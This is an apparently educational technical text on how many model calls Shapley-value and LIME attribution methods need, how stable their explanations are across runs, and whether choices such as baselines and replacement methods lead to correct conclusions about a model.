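The software library's version also uses paired masks and avoids repeats, which accounts for most of its advantage over plain KernelSHAP. Across all eight datasets, Leverage SHAP roughly halved the remaining error. On Communities, the hardest dataset in the table, its overall error was still about 12% of the size of the scores. The experiment used only ensembles of decision trees, because fast methods exist for computing their exact scores to compare with the estimates.

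### Surrogates that include interactions

A linear surrogate leaves every interaction in the error, so a surrogate that can represent interactions should need fewer model calls. The surrogate's Shapley values must also be easy to calculate. Decision trees meet both requirements, and Witter and colleagues use them in a method called Tree MSR. Like ProxySHAP, Tree MSR calculates the trees' Shapley values exactly and adds a correction estimated from the trees' errors.

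Using the same masks to fit the trees and to estimate the correction causes a bias, because trees fit their training data better than new data, so the errors look too small. Witter and colleagues avoid this by dividing the masks into ten parts. They fit the trees to nine parts and estimate the errors from the tenth, then repeat this for each part and average the results. Fitting the trees once to all the masks was 2.6 to 9.9 times as fast, but the error was typically 1.8 times as large. For a large network, the extra fitting time should hardly matter, because the model calls take much longer.

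With 40 masks per input, Tree MSR's average error over eight datasets was 0.00014, measured as in the table above. Leverage SHAP's error was 3.4 times as large, KernelSHAP's 6.5 times and permutation sampling's 11 times. The gain varied widely by dataset. Tree MSR was only slightly better than Leverage SHAP on the Independent dataset and slightly worse on Real Estate.

Witter and colleagues used neural networks for datasets with fewer than 30 inputs, where they could run every mask. For datasets with more inputs, they used random forests, which a tree surrogate can imitate easily. The results on the datasets with fewer inputs are therefore better evidence about deep networks. Tree MSR was worse than KernelSHAP at small budgets because there were too few masks to fit good trees.

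PolySHAP (2026) uses a polynomial surrogate with terms for groups of inputs as well as single inputs. The number of terms rises quickly. Fifty superpixels have 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and 784 pixels have 306,936 pairs. If each mask is already paired with its complement, terms for two inputs should add little, because the odd part of a two-way interaction is linear. Terms for three or more inputs should help more, but they also need the most masks.

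### Choosing the next mask from earlier results

The methods so far set the rule for drawing masks before computing any outputs. *ShapleIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses masks one at a time. It fits a Gaussian process, a surrogate that predicts the output for each mask and gives the uncertainty of that prediction. The surrogate assumes that masks that differ in only a few inputs have similar outputs, and it learns from the outputs how much each input matters to this similarity.

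Shapley values are weighted sums of the outputs for all the masks, so uncertainty about the outputs carries over directly to the scores. The method selects the mask whose output would most reduce the uncertainty about the scores, runs the model on it, refits the surrogate and repeats. Calculating this reduction directly would involve all 2ⁿ masks at every step, but Rundel and colleagues found a formula whose computation time grows only polynomially with n. If the method eventually runs the model on every mask, it returns the exact Shapley values.

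Rundel and colleagues tested this on problems with 8 to 101 inputs and reported better accuracy than existing methods when the budget is small. Several of the problems require retraining a model for every mask, so saving even a few runs is worthwhile. For an ordinary image classifier, choosing a mask could take longer than running the model on it. The method also has to choose masks in sequence, while a computer can run the model on thousands of randomly drawn masks in parallel.

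Liu and colleagues sample masks in two batches, each of which can run in parallel. They use the first batch to fit a surrogate and find which masks are likely to have large errors, then draw the second with probabilities based on that information. They report lower errors than existing estimators for the same number of calls.

### Deciding when to stop

A user with a new network knows neither σ nor γ, so it is safer to measure the error during the run than to rely on a fixed budget. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below a chosen share t of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, such as 1%. Since the variance falls in proportion to the number of masks, one can also forecast the total:

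masks needed = masks so far × (current share / t)²

If the largest standard error is 5% of the gap after 1,000 masks, reaching 1% should take about 25,000 masks in total. In tests, early forecasts of this number tended to be too high and became more accurate as the run continued.

KernelSHAP does not produce a standard error by itself. Covert and Lee estimate one by also calculating scores separately for small batches of masks and measuring how much the scores vary between batches. If each batch is a tenth of the whole sample, the variance for the whole sample is about a tenth of the variance between batches. Each batch needs enough masks to determine all the scores, so the method needs a fairly large sample when there are hundreds of inputs.

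Each mask takes one model call only with a single fixed baseline. If v(S) is an average over 100 replacement examples, 25,000 masks take 2.5 million calls. Covert and Lee avoid this when explaining a model's behaviour over a whole dataset by drawing one random example for each mask and letting the regression average out the extra noise. This was much faster than averaging over the dataset for every mask, which was too slow to finish. The same approach should work for a single prediction with random replacement values, because Shapley values are additive, though each mask's output is then noisier.

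### Moving the cost to training

All these methods start again for each new prediction. A bank that explains every loan decision could instead train a second network to predict the Shapley values directly, as in FastSHAP. Once trained, the second network explains each prediction in one run. This is called amortised explanation, because it spreads the computation used in training over all the later explanations.

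Training a second network to produce explanations, known as amortisation, saves model calls only if people want enough explanations. Suppose training takes 10 million calls to the original model and a direct estimate takes 2,000. The two approaches then use the same number of calls after 5,000 explanations, ignoring the computation for the second network itself. A researcher who wants to examine 20 predictions should estimate their Shapley values directly. Musco and Witter treat amortisation as a separate problem because Leverage SHAP needs only model outputs for the one prediction being explained.

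More model calls reduce sampling error, but running an amortised method's second network again returns the same scores, right or wrong. Its errors may be larger for inputs unlike its training data, and changing the original model can make all its scores out of date. A sensible check is to run a sampling method on a few predictions and compare the results.

### Budgets for language models

The choice of inputs is especially important for language models. A document of 2,000 words might have 100 sentences. Following 25 orders takes 49,977 calls if each word is an input and 2,477 if each sentence is. Musco and Witter's table uses a budget of ten masks per input, which would take 20,000 calls for words or 1,000 for sentences.

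Methods that also search for interactions, such as SPEX, can need tens of thousands of model calls. In a thousand calls on the 2,000-word document, the model processes 2 million words if a placeholder replaces each missing word, or about 1 million if the masks delete half of the text. Measuring the probability of the original answer reduces the computation, because the model can score a recorded 200-token answer in one run, while writing a new answer of that length normally takes 200 steps.

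ContextCite, which traces a language model's answer to parts of the text in its prompt, uses fewer model calls by fitting a sparse linear surrogate. An ordinary regression with 1,000 sentences needs at least 1,000 masks. If only a few sentences matter, a sparse regression such as the Lasso can find them with far fewer masks, because in theory the number needed grows with the number of important sentences times the logarithm of the total.

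The saving depends on the answer's score being close to a sum of separate contributions. Suppose the score is 1 when three particular sentences are all present and 0 otherwise. With masks that keep each sentence half the time, the best linear surrogate gives each of the three a coefficient of 0.25 and explains only 43% of the variance. The other 57% acts as noise in the regression, which therefore needs more masks to distinguish these three sentences from the rest.

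## How much do the explanations change when the method is run again?

Explanations from random masks or orders depend on the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. With a single random order, fever scores +5 under some seeds and −3 under others, although its Shapley value is 1. These differences shrink with more model calls, because every run estimates the same quantity.

Changing a setting can change the explanation even without random sampling. When LIME runs on all four masks for fever and cough, each symptom's score still falls from 1 to −3 as the kernel narrows. Each kernel width defines a different quantity, and more calls only make the estimate of each one more precise. An explanation can also change because the input is slightly different, for example when one patient is a year older than another. More calls won't remove that change either, and they shouldn't if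 the network treats the two patients differently.

Most papers on LIME use "stability" to mean that explanations agree between repeated runs, but some use it to mean that they agree between similar inputs, so two stability results may not be comparable.

### Measuring agreement between runs

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two measures, each ranging from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) compares every pair of runs and averages the share of listed inputs that the two have in common. Two runs that each pick 7 of 20 inputs at random still share 2.45 on average, which gives a VSI of 35.

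The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the sizes of the scores. Each run gives every selected input a 95% confidence interval, and the index is the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, averaged over the inputs. This standard is lenient because, if the intervals are accurate, fewer than 1% of pairs fail to overlap, however few masks each run used. Very noisy scores with wide intervals can therefore have a high CSI. A low CSI is more informative because it means that the runs differ by more than expected from the regression's error estimate.

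Visani and colleagues tried the indices on a credit-risk model built from data on 56,311 loan applicants. They first cut the model to 20 inputs, because LIME gave nearly all the inputs of a 100-input model similarly low scores. They then ran LIME ten times on one applicant and kept seven inputs per run. The runs agreed when the settings were well chosen, but a poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty produced a different explanation almost every time.

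### A hundred runs on one case

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest of 500 trees to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements. They then ran LIME 100 times on one case. Each run used 1,000 random examples and selected five inputs. Only three inputs were selected consistently, and their order changed between runs.

The Jaccard index measures agreement between two runs' lists of top inputs. It is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either list. Over 20 runs on a single case, the average index was 0.61 for the top input, so 61% of pairs of runs put the same input first. It was 1 for the top two, so every run had the same two inputs there and only their order changed. For the top five it was 0.59.

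That case was less stable than most. The table gives averages over 50 cases for the tumours and for a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis in intensive-care patients. The network has 600 inputs, 25 measurements at each of 24 time steps. S-LIME is the paper's modified version of LIME.

| Inputs compared | Tumours, LIME | Tumours, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
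| Top 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Top 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Top 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

For the sepsis network, then, two runs of LIME name a different top input nearly half the time.

LIME's explanations change between runs partly because of how it selects inputs. Zhou and colleagues show this with the formula x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, which has no noise and no interactions. An ordinary regression on all three inputs would return the exact weights in every run. But the Lasso adds inputs one at a time, and with 1,000 samples it added x₃ before x₂ in about 20% of runs, so a user who asked for two inputs would have received the wrong pair in those runs.

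### Drawing masks until the selection settles

At each step, the Lasso adds the input that correlates most strongly with the part of the output that the surrogate does not yet explain. S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate is far enough ahead of the runner-up for a new sample to give the same choice. The gap between their correlations has to exceed

Z × √(2s²/n)

where n is the number of samples, s² is the variance of the gap for one sample, and Z depends on the chosen error rate (1.645 for 5%). The 2 is there because the repeat run would be as noisy as the current one. If the gap is too small, S-LIME calculates how many samples should be enough and starts again. For example, if 1,000 samples give a gap of only 0.6 times the square root, the next attempt uses 1,000 × (1.645/0.6)², or about 7,500.

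No number of samples can separate two inputs that matter equally, so S-LIME needs an upper limit. Zhou and colleagues set it at 10,000 samples for the tumours and 100,000 for sepsis, while ordinary LIME used 1,000. If the calculated number of samples exceeds the limit, S-LIME runs one last time without testing, and the guarantee no longer applies. The table doesn't show how much the test contributes, because ordinary LIME would also have been more stable with 10 or 100 times as many samples. The test does let S-LIME make the extra calls only for the cases that need them.

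Another option is to report the uncertainty instead of removing it. BayesLIME, which Dylan Slack and co-authors introduced in 2020, puts a probability distribution on the surrogate's coefficients, so each score comes with an interval. Computing the intervals takes no extra model calls, but halving their width takes about four times as many calls in total. Zhou and colleagues describe S-LIME as a counterpart that doesn't require the user to choose a prior, the distribution a Bayesian method assumes before using any data.

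### How many calls does it take to rank two close scores?

Shapley values don't depend on a selection step, but their estimated ranking can still change from run to run. Suppose two inputs have Shapley values of 0.30 and 0.28, a single order gives each score with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the draws for the two inputs are independent. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71 for one order and 0.71/√m for m orders. For the gap of 0.02 to equal two standard errors,

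m = (2 × 0.71 / 0.02)² ≈ 5,000 orders.

With 100 inputs, that takes about 500,000 model calls. With Captum's default of 25 orders, 44% of runs would put the wrong input first. With a gap of 0.10, 200 orders would be enough.

When two inputs are scored along the same orders, their scores usually depend on each other. If either input makes the other redundant, one tends to score high when the other scores low, and the number of orders needed can rise to 10,000. If both tend to score high in the same orders, fewer are needed.

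*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides tests for rankings from SHAP, LIME and other methods. Its procedure compares the highest score with every lower one. If the lead is significant each time, it does the same for the second-highest score, and so on until a lead is not significant. The ranks confirmed by then are all correct with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user chose. The procedure works on existing scores with known standard errors, so it needs no further model calls.

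For two inputs with equal standard errors, their formula reduces to the ordinary two-sided test, which at the 5% level requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors. In the example, 5,000 orders give the right ranking in about 98% of runs, but the observed gap passes the test in only about half of the runs. Passing it in 90% of runs would take about 13,000 orders, or 1.3 million calls.

Many users need to know which two inputs rank highest, not which of the two comes first. Goldwasser and Hooker have a separate test for this, which can take far fewer model calls. If the third-highest Shapley value in the example is 0.10, sampling about 62 orders separates it from 0.28 by two standard errors, which takes about 6,100 calls.

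Checking the test after every batch of samples and stopping once it succeeds makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore offer a sequential test that accounts for repeated checks. Their other algorithm, StableSHAP, calculates how many more samples the uncertain pairs need and uses the additional calls on those pairs. In the example, sampling only the two close inputs, with two calls per draw, would take 2 × 5,000 × 2 = 20,000 calls instead of 500,000.

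The tests assume that the scores are independent, unbiased and normally distributed. KernelSHAP's scores are slightly correlated because they come from the same masks, but Goldwasser and Hooker found that the tests' error rates still stayed within the specified limits and that the tests were somewhat conservative.

A more recent measure uses repeated runs instead of standard errors. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a method many times, plot the distribution of each input's score, and use the overlap between two distributions to calculate a distance. The distance is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. For the scores of 0.30 and 0.28, their formula for normal distributions gives a distance of 0.15 with 25 orders and 0.91 with 5,000. To find how far down the ranking the order can be trusted, a reader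 can count the top-ranked inputs whose distances all exceed a chosen threshold.

Conti and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 cases from four tabular datasets. With random forests, SHAP's reliable ranking was at least as long as LIME's in 74% of cases on heart disease data, 96% on mobile phone data, and all cases on the other two datasets. On those two, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run, which they attribute to the large sample. This can easily happen in tables with few columns, because a model with ten inputs has only 1,024 masks and a large sample can cover nearly all of them. A language model's prompt with hundreds of words has far too many masks to cover this way.

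### Masks with almost no weight

LIME's settings can also determine how much its scores vary between seeds. Tan and colleagues explained predictions for 100 photographs with ten seeds each, using the same superpixels in every run. At a kernel width of 0.25, the top 20 superpixels from different seeds had a Jaccard index of about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 masks. For an image with 40 superpixels, two random choices of 20 would share about ten, for a Jaccard index of 10/30 = 0.33.

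The explanations change between runs because almost all the masks have too little weight to affect the regression. In an image with 20 superpixels, a random mask keeps at least 19 of them with a probability of 21/2²⁰, or about 0.00002, so only about 4% of runs with 2,000 masks would include one. Every other mask has a weight below 10⁻¹³ at this kernel width and with this distance measure. The ridge penalty therefore shrinks all the scores to nearly zero, and tiny random differences decide the ranking. Removing the penalty helped only a little, since the regression then depends on the few masks with the largest weights, but weighting all masks equally helped much more.

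Tan and colleagues' alternative, GLIME, uses the equivalent procedure described earlier. Every mask counts equally, and a narrower kernel means switching off fewer superpixels. They report stable explanations with only 200 to 400 masks. They found the same advantage over LIME with a small Swin Transformer, which classifies images, and with DistilBERT on film reviews.

GLIME's results look less impressive when you consider how many superpixels it switches off. The middle column below gives that number for an image with 40 superpixels, calculated from GLIME's sampling formula, and the last column gives the measured agreement between the top-20 lists.

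| Kernel width | Superpixels switched off per mask | Jaccard index with 1,024 masks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000045 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 10.8 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 19.6 | 0.661 |

At a width of 0.25, only about one run in 200 would switch off any superpixels. The other runs would feed the network 1,024 copies of the original photograph, so a regression could not estimate the effect of any superpixel. The explanations in the first row probably agree almost perfectly because they are empty. Once the masks begin to vary, the index drops to between 0.66 and 0.77. Tan and colleagues' bound on the number of masks is consistent with this explanation, as it includes a factor of about 6 × 10²⁷ at the narrowest width.

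Another version of GLIME adds Gaussian noise to the image instead of switching superpixels off. Its index was 0.87 or higher at every width, with as few as 128 samples, and it needs no baseline. But like C-LIME, it measures how the output responds to shifts around the original image, so, unlike LIME, it doesn't show what happens when a superpixel is missing.

### Choosing a kernel width and a baseline

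A wider kernel makes LIME more stable, because more masks contribute to the fit, but the surrogate then has to approximate the model over a larger region. When Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) widened the kernel for a curve with one input in *OptiLIME*, the CSI rose and the surrogate's R² fell. They also argue against the ridge penalty, because it normally limits the influence of noise in the data, and a model's outputs contain no noise.

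In OptiLIME, the user sets a target R², such as 0.9, and the method searches for the widest kernel that still reaches it. Visani and colleagues applied it to a model that uses 79 inputs to predict the risk of death. The search produced a narrower kernel for one person than for another, probably because the model is less linear around the first person. The narrower kernel made that person's explanation less stable.

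Each search tried 10 random widths and 30 chosen ones, and took about two minutes per person on a laptop. If each trial draws 5,000 new samples, a search makes 200,000 model calls. Refitting the surrogate to a single set of samples at all 40 widths would require far fewer calls.

With OptiLIME, the user chooses a target R² instead of an arbitrary kernel width. The target is easier to interpret, but two users who choose 0.8 and 0.9 may still get different explanations.

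Comparing baselines takes new model calls because each baseline produces different masked images. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with six baselines: black, white, red, blue, yellow and each superpixel's average colour. Even with more than 2,000 masks, the average Jaccard index for the top superpixel stayed below 0.7, so two baselines disagreed on which superpixel matters most in over 30% of comparisons. Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise. The rest would remain with any number of masks, because replacing a patch of sky with black changes the image differently from replacing it with blue.

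### Nearly identical inputs

David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola argued in 2018 that a small change in the input should change a local explanation only slightly. Conti and colleagues credit them with the first formal measure of this property, and Visani and colleagues cite their paper as evidence that LIME lacks it.

Conti and colleagues also summarise a later objection that the measure assumes the model behaves similarly on both inputs. Suppose a model outputs 1 (approve the loan) if the applicant's income is at least €30,000, and 0 (reject it) otherwise. With a baseline of zero, income has a Shapley value of 0 for an applicant who earns €29,999 and 1 for one who earns €30,001. The jump is correct, and a smoother explanation would misrepresent the model.

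The researchers who raised the objection proposed comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output or in its internal representation of the input. Comparing it with the output can distinguish the loan example from the earlier jump in the integrated gradients of min(x₁, x₂). For the loan, the explanation and the output both change by 1. In the earlier example, the integrated gradient of x₁ changed 29 times as much as the output, while its Shapley value changed half as much as the output. Comparing it with the internal representation doesn't work on a model with private weights.

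Sampling noise is easy to mistake for a difference between two inputs. With 25 orders and a standard deviation of 0.5 per order, two runs on the same input typically differ by about 0.14. A comparison of similar inputs should therefore use the same masks or orders for both, so that much of the noise cancels.

### Agreement without accuracy

The simplest way to make an explanation repeatable is to fix the random seed. Every run then draws the same masks and returns the same scores, with the same errors. In the example with scores of 0.30 and 0.28, 44% of seeds put the wrong input first after 25 orders, and fixing one of those seeds gives the wrong ranking every time. A fixed seed helps reproduce a published result, but testing stability requires running the method with different seeds.

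DLIME, another variant of LIME, removes the randomness by fitting its surrogate to a cluster of similar training examples instead of randomly generated ones. Visani and colleagues point out that DLIME may approximate the model badly where there are few training examples. It also needs the training data, which users of a commercial model rarely have.

A heavy penalty has a similar effect. As the penalty grows, every coefficient approaches zero regardless of the masks, so the runs agree more closely and the CSI would improve, even though the scores contain less information about the model. Visani and colleagues acknowledge that their indices measure only whether LIME's runs agree with one another, and that the explanations may still describe the model poorly.

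Averaging several runs with different seeds reduces the random error, but not the shrinkage that a penalty causes in each run. For Shapley value sampling, which has no penalty, averaging ten runs is the same as doing one run with ten times as many orders. For LIME, putting the masks from all ten runs into a single regression is better, because the default penalty stays the same size however many masks there are, so it has about a tenth of the influence with ten times as much data.

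## Do the attributions support correct conclusions about the model?

With unlimited model calls, Shapley value sampling would return the exact Shapley values on every run. A reader could still draw a wrong conclusion from them, because they depend on how the method switches inputs off, and because the reader's question may not be about an average over many masks.

### The baseline changes the scores

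So far, the baseline for the fever and cough scores has been someone with neither symptom, but any other patient could serve as the baseline. If the baseline patient has a fever but no cough, replacing the patient's fever value with the baseline's changes nothing, because both patients have a fever. Cough then accounts for the whole difference between their sickness scores, 2 − 5 = −3.

| Baseline patient has | Baseline's sickness score | Score of fever | Score of cough | Total |
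|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fever only | 5 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Cough only | 5 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Both symptoms | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many methods use background data, a set of examples that supply the replacement values, instead of a single baseline. By additivity, the resulting scores are weighted averages of the rows above. If 70% of the background has neither symptom and the other three groups make up 10% each, fever and cough each score 0.4. If the four groups are equally large, fever and cough each score −0.5. Both results are exact. The signs differ because the patient's sickness score of 2 is above the first background's average of 1.2 but below the second's average of 3. Whether fever "raised" the score therefore depends on the background chosen.

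Sundararajan and Najmi see a use for this freedom in explaining a rejected loan. They suggest a baseline that shares the applicant's age and anything else she cannot change, so that those inputs score zero and the whole difference is attributed to things she can act on. But they also list many earlier methods that compute Shapley values from different versions of v, and they argue that the resulting disagreements make Shapley's uniqueness proof meaningless for attribution. The proof establishes a unique set of scores only after v has been chosen.

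Background data can also give unequal scores to inputs that a model treats identically. Suppose a model adds two inputs, each of which is either 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90% of the data and the second in 10%. For an example where both are 2, the first scores 0.1 and the second 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the value farther from its average should get more credit for an unusual output. That is reasonable, but the 0.1 does not mean that the model gives the first input little weight.

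### Two ways to fill in missing inputs

There are two ways to draw replacement values from data. Independent replacement ignores the values that the mask keeps, while conditional replacement draws values that are likely given the kept ones. The two methods are guaranteed to give the same v only if the inputs are statistically independent, which is rare in real data.

Janzing and his co-authors show the difference with a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, both inputs are 1 half of the time and both are 0 the other half. The table shows the attributions for an example where both are 1.

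| | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| v with neither kept | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v with x₁ kept | 1 | 1 |
| v with x₂ kept | 0.5 | 1 |
| v with both kept | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

Conditional replacement gives the ignored input half of the credit, because its value reveals the value of x₁.

Janzing and colleagues prefer independent replacement because the numbers fed to a model cause its output. To find the effect of some of those numbers, one sets them and lets the others vary as they usually do, which is what independent replacement does. It doesn't matter how age, income or illness affect one another in the world, since only the model's inputs change.

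Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that KernelSHAP is defined with conditional replacement but its algorithm uses independent replacement. Lundberg and Lee had presented independent replacement as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is the correct method and the definition is the mistake.

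The main objection to independent replacement is that it runs the model on inputs that could never occur. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. If an example has the values 2, 3 and 6, replacing the third value may give the model 2, 3 and −1. The model learned nothing about such inputs in training, yet its outputs for them affect the scores.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured the resulting errors in a problem with a known answer. They generated 10,000 examples with 20 inputs each. In 99% of the examples, the inputs were all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five inputs were close to one of these values and the other fifteen were close to the other. A tree-based detector identified the outliers perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an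 explanation as wrong unless the first five inputs had the five highest scores. With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data had very little noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement had a much lower error rate. Independent replacement often mixed values near 0 with values near 1, which created new outliers that the detector flagged even when the mask had removed the first five inputs.

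This test suits conditional replacement because Frye and colleagues knew how the data were generated and could draw replacements from the exact distribution. The known answer also concerns why an example is unusual, rather than how the detector behaves. The detector does respond to the artificial mixtures, so the scores from independent replacement may still describe it correctly.

With real data, one has to estimate the conditional distributions. Sundararajan and Najmi show that using the training examples themselves as the distribution can give every input the same score, whatever the model computes. This happens when no other example shares any exact value with the one being explained, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause it. Once a mask keeps any input, the only matching example is the original, so the first input in each order gets the entire change. Averaging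 over all orders then makes the scores equal. Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model on diabetes data. The model used only three of the ten inputs, but the conditional method gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

Frye and colleagues instead train a second model, either to generate plausible replacements or to predict v directly. This works for larger inputs, but any errors in the second model become errors in the explanation.

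Kumar and colleagues show that conditional scores also change when a dataset contains a duplicate column. Suppose A and B are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model outputs their product. When both are +1, each has a conditional Shapley value of 0.5. If the explanation also includes C, an exact copy of B, the score of A rises to 0.67 and B and C get 0.17 each, although the model's predictions are the same. With independent replacement, the scores depend instead on which of the two identical columns the model uses.

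Frye and colleagues prefer conditional replacement partly because it gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on all realistic inputs, while independent replacement may not. People can also deliberately build models for which independent replacement gives misleading explanations.

According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), the choice between independent and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. Independent replacement suits someone studying what a network does with its inputs, while conditional replacement suits someone using a network to learn which measurements carry information about a disease. An experiment by Frye and colleagues supports the second use. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs, then trained a new forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of answers. The average gain in accuracy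 from adding an answer agreed with that answer's conditional score averaged over the dataset.

The usual fixed baselines for images and text share the main weakness of independent replacement because they also give the network inputs unlike its training data.

### Do Shapley's properties suit explanations?

Kumar and colleagues also question the properties of Shapley values, starting with additivity. They cite a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient", since the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. Additivity makes sense for a model that sums separate effects. But suppose a model multiplies three independent inputs, each with an average of zero. If their values are 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input scores 1/3, the same as if all three values were 1.

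The equal scores correctly reflect the effect of removing an input, because replacing any one input with its average of 0 makes the output 0. But they don't show which change would affect the output most. Raising the inputs by 1, one at a time, increases the output by 0.1, 1 and 10.

One argument that Shapley values are the only acceptable scores also has a gap. Lundberg and Lee claim that only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, consistency and a rule that missing inputs score zero. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample, a method that always adds the inputs in the same order and gives each input the change it makes to the model's output. For a product of three inputs that are all 1, with a baseline of 0, the last input gets 1 and the others get 0. This method satisfies all three conditions, so excluding it requires symmetry as well.

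Kumar and colleagues then compare Shapley values with how people explain things to one another. People usually explain why one thing happened rather than another, and select a few causes. In an example from the literature on explanation, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. The argument is that people prefer temperature as the explanation, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference incompatible with dividing credit among the causes.

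The scores show that the conflict is only partial. For a beetle with both mutations, temperature has a Shapley value of 2/3 and each mutation has 1/6, so temperature still ranks highest. For a beetle with only one mutation, temperature and that mutation get 1/2 each, and these scores do not show that the other mutation would have had the same effect.

Readers can also misunderstand correct scores. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and co-authors in which many data scientists had an inaccurate idea of what a SHAP analysis shows, but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Another study cited by Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

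### Credit for inputs that cannot change the prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. They consider sets of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other inputs are, but no longer guarantee it if any member is removed. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. They prove that, for some models, an irrelevant input has a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant input has a Shapley value of zero.

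Two inputs are enough to construct a case like this. Suppose the four combinations below are equally common and we want to explain the first row.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

Keeping x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant. Keeping only x₂ = 1 does not, so x₂ is irrelevant. If the method averages over the missing inputs, the average output v is 1.5 with neither input kept, 1 with only x₁ kept, 0.5 with only x₂ kept, and 1 with both kept. Adding x₁ first lowers v by 0.5 and adding it second raises v by 0.5, so the relevant input has a Shapley value of 0, while the irrelevant input x₂ has a value of −0.5. A fixed baseline of zero also gives the irrelevant input the larger score in magnitude, with scores of −1 for x₁ and −2 for x₂.

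Later papers extend the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outscore relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of inputs. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that an irrelevant input can have the largest score, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs similar cases for regression and for continuous models. These proofs do not establish how often trained networks behave like the constructed functions, and *A Refutation* leaves the distribution of such functions to future research.

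The dispute is partly about the word "irrelevant". Under the causal definition, one of several that *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes, an input is irrelevant only if setting it to different values never changes the distribution of the outcome. By this definition, x₂ is relevant to the model's output in the example, because setting it to 1 makes the output 0 or 1 with equal probability, and setting it to 0 makes it 1 or 4 with equal probability. The Shapley value reflects this effect, which disappears when x₁ is 1. So a large score does not show that changing that input alone would change the prediction.

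In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the group behind these proofs called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". Its later paper, *The Explanation Game* (2025), instead blames the usual choice of v and proposes a replacement that it claims removes the problems. In the example, setting v(S) to 1 if the values in S guarantee the prediction, and to 0 otherwise, gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. But running a large network on a sample of masks cannot establish such a guarantee, which has to hold for every possible value of the other inputs.

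### What happens if an input changes a little?

A positive score is not necessarily a reason to increase the input, though it is easy to read it as one. Kumar and colleagues give a counterexample with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)². If x follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is 0. At x = 1 the output is 2, its maximum, so the input scores +2 even though any change to x would lower the output.

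*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this problem. Each of the three functions below connects its listed points with straight lines, and the last line continues beyond x = 1. With a baseline of 0, each function has a score of f(1) − f(0) = 1.

| Function | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | Slope at x = 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
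| Straight line | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Rises, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rises, then falls | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The score is correct for all three, but a small increase in x would raise the output of the first, leave the second unchanged and lower the third. A function that matches the straight line from 0.5 onwards but starts at 5 when x = 0 would respond to that increase as the line does, yet its score would be −4.

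Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. Completeness is another name for efficiency. Linear means that if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's score depends only on its own function. Suppose a user uses the scores to choose between two descriptions of how the output behaves near the current input, such as "rising" and "falling". Each description has a worst-case model, the one among those it fits on which the user is least likely to choose correctly. The user's probabilities of choosing correctly on these two models add up to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves.

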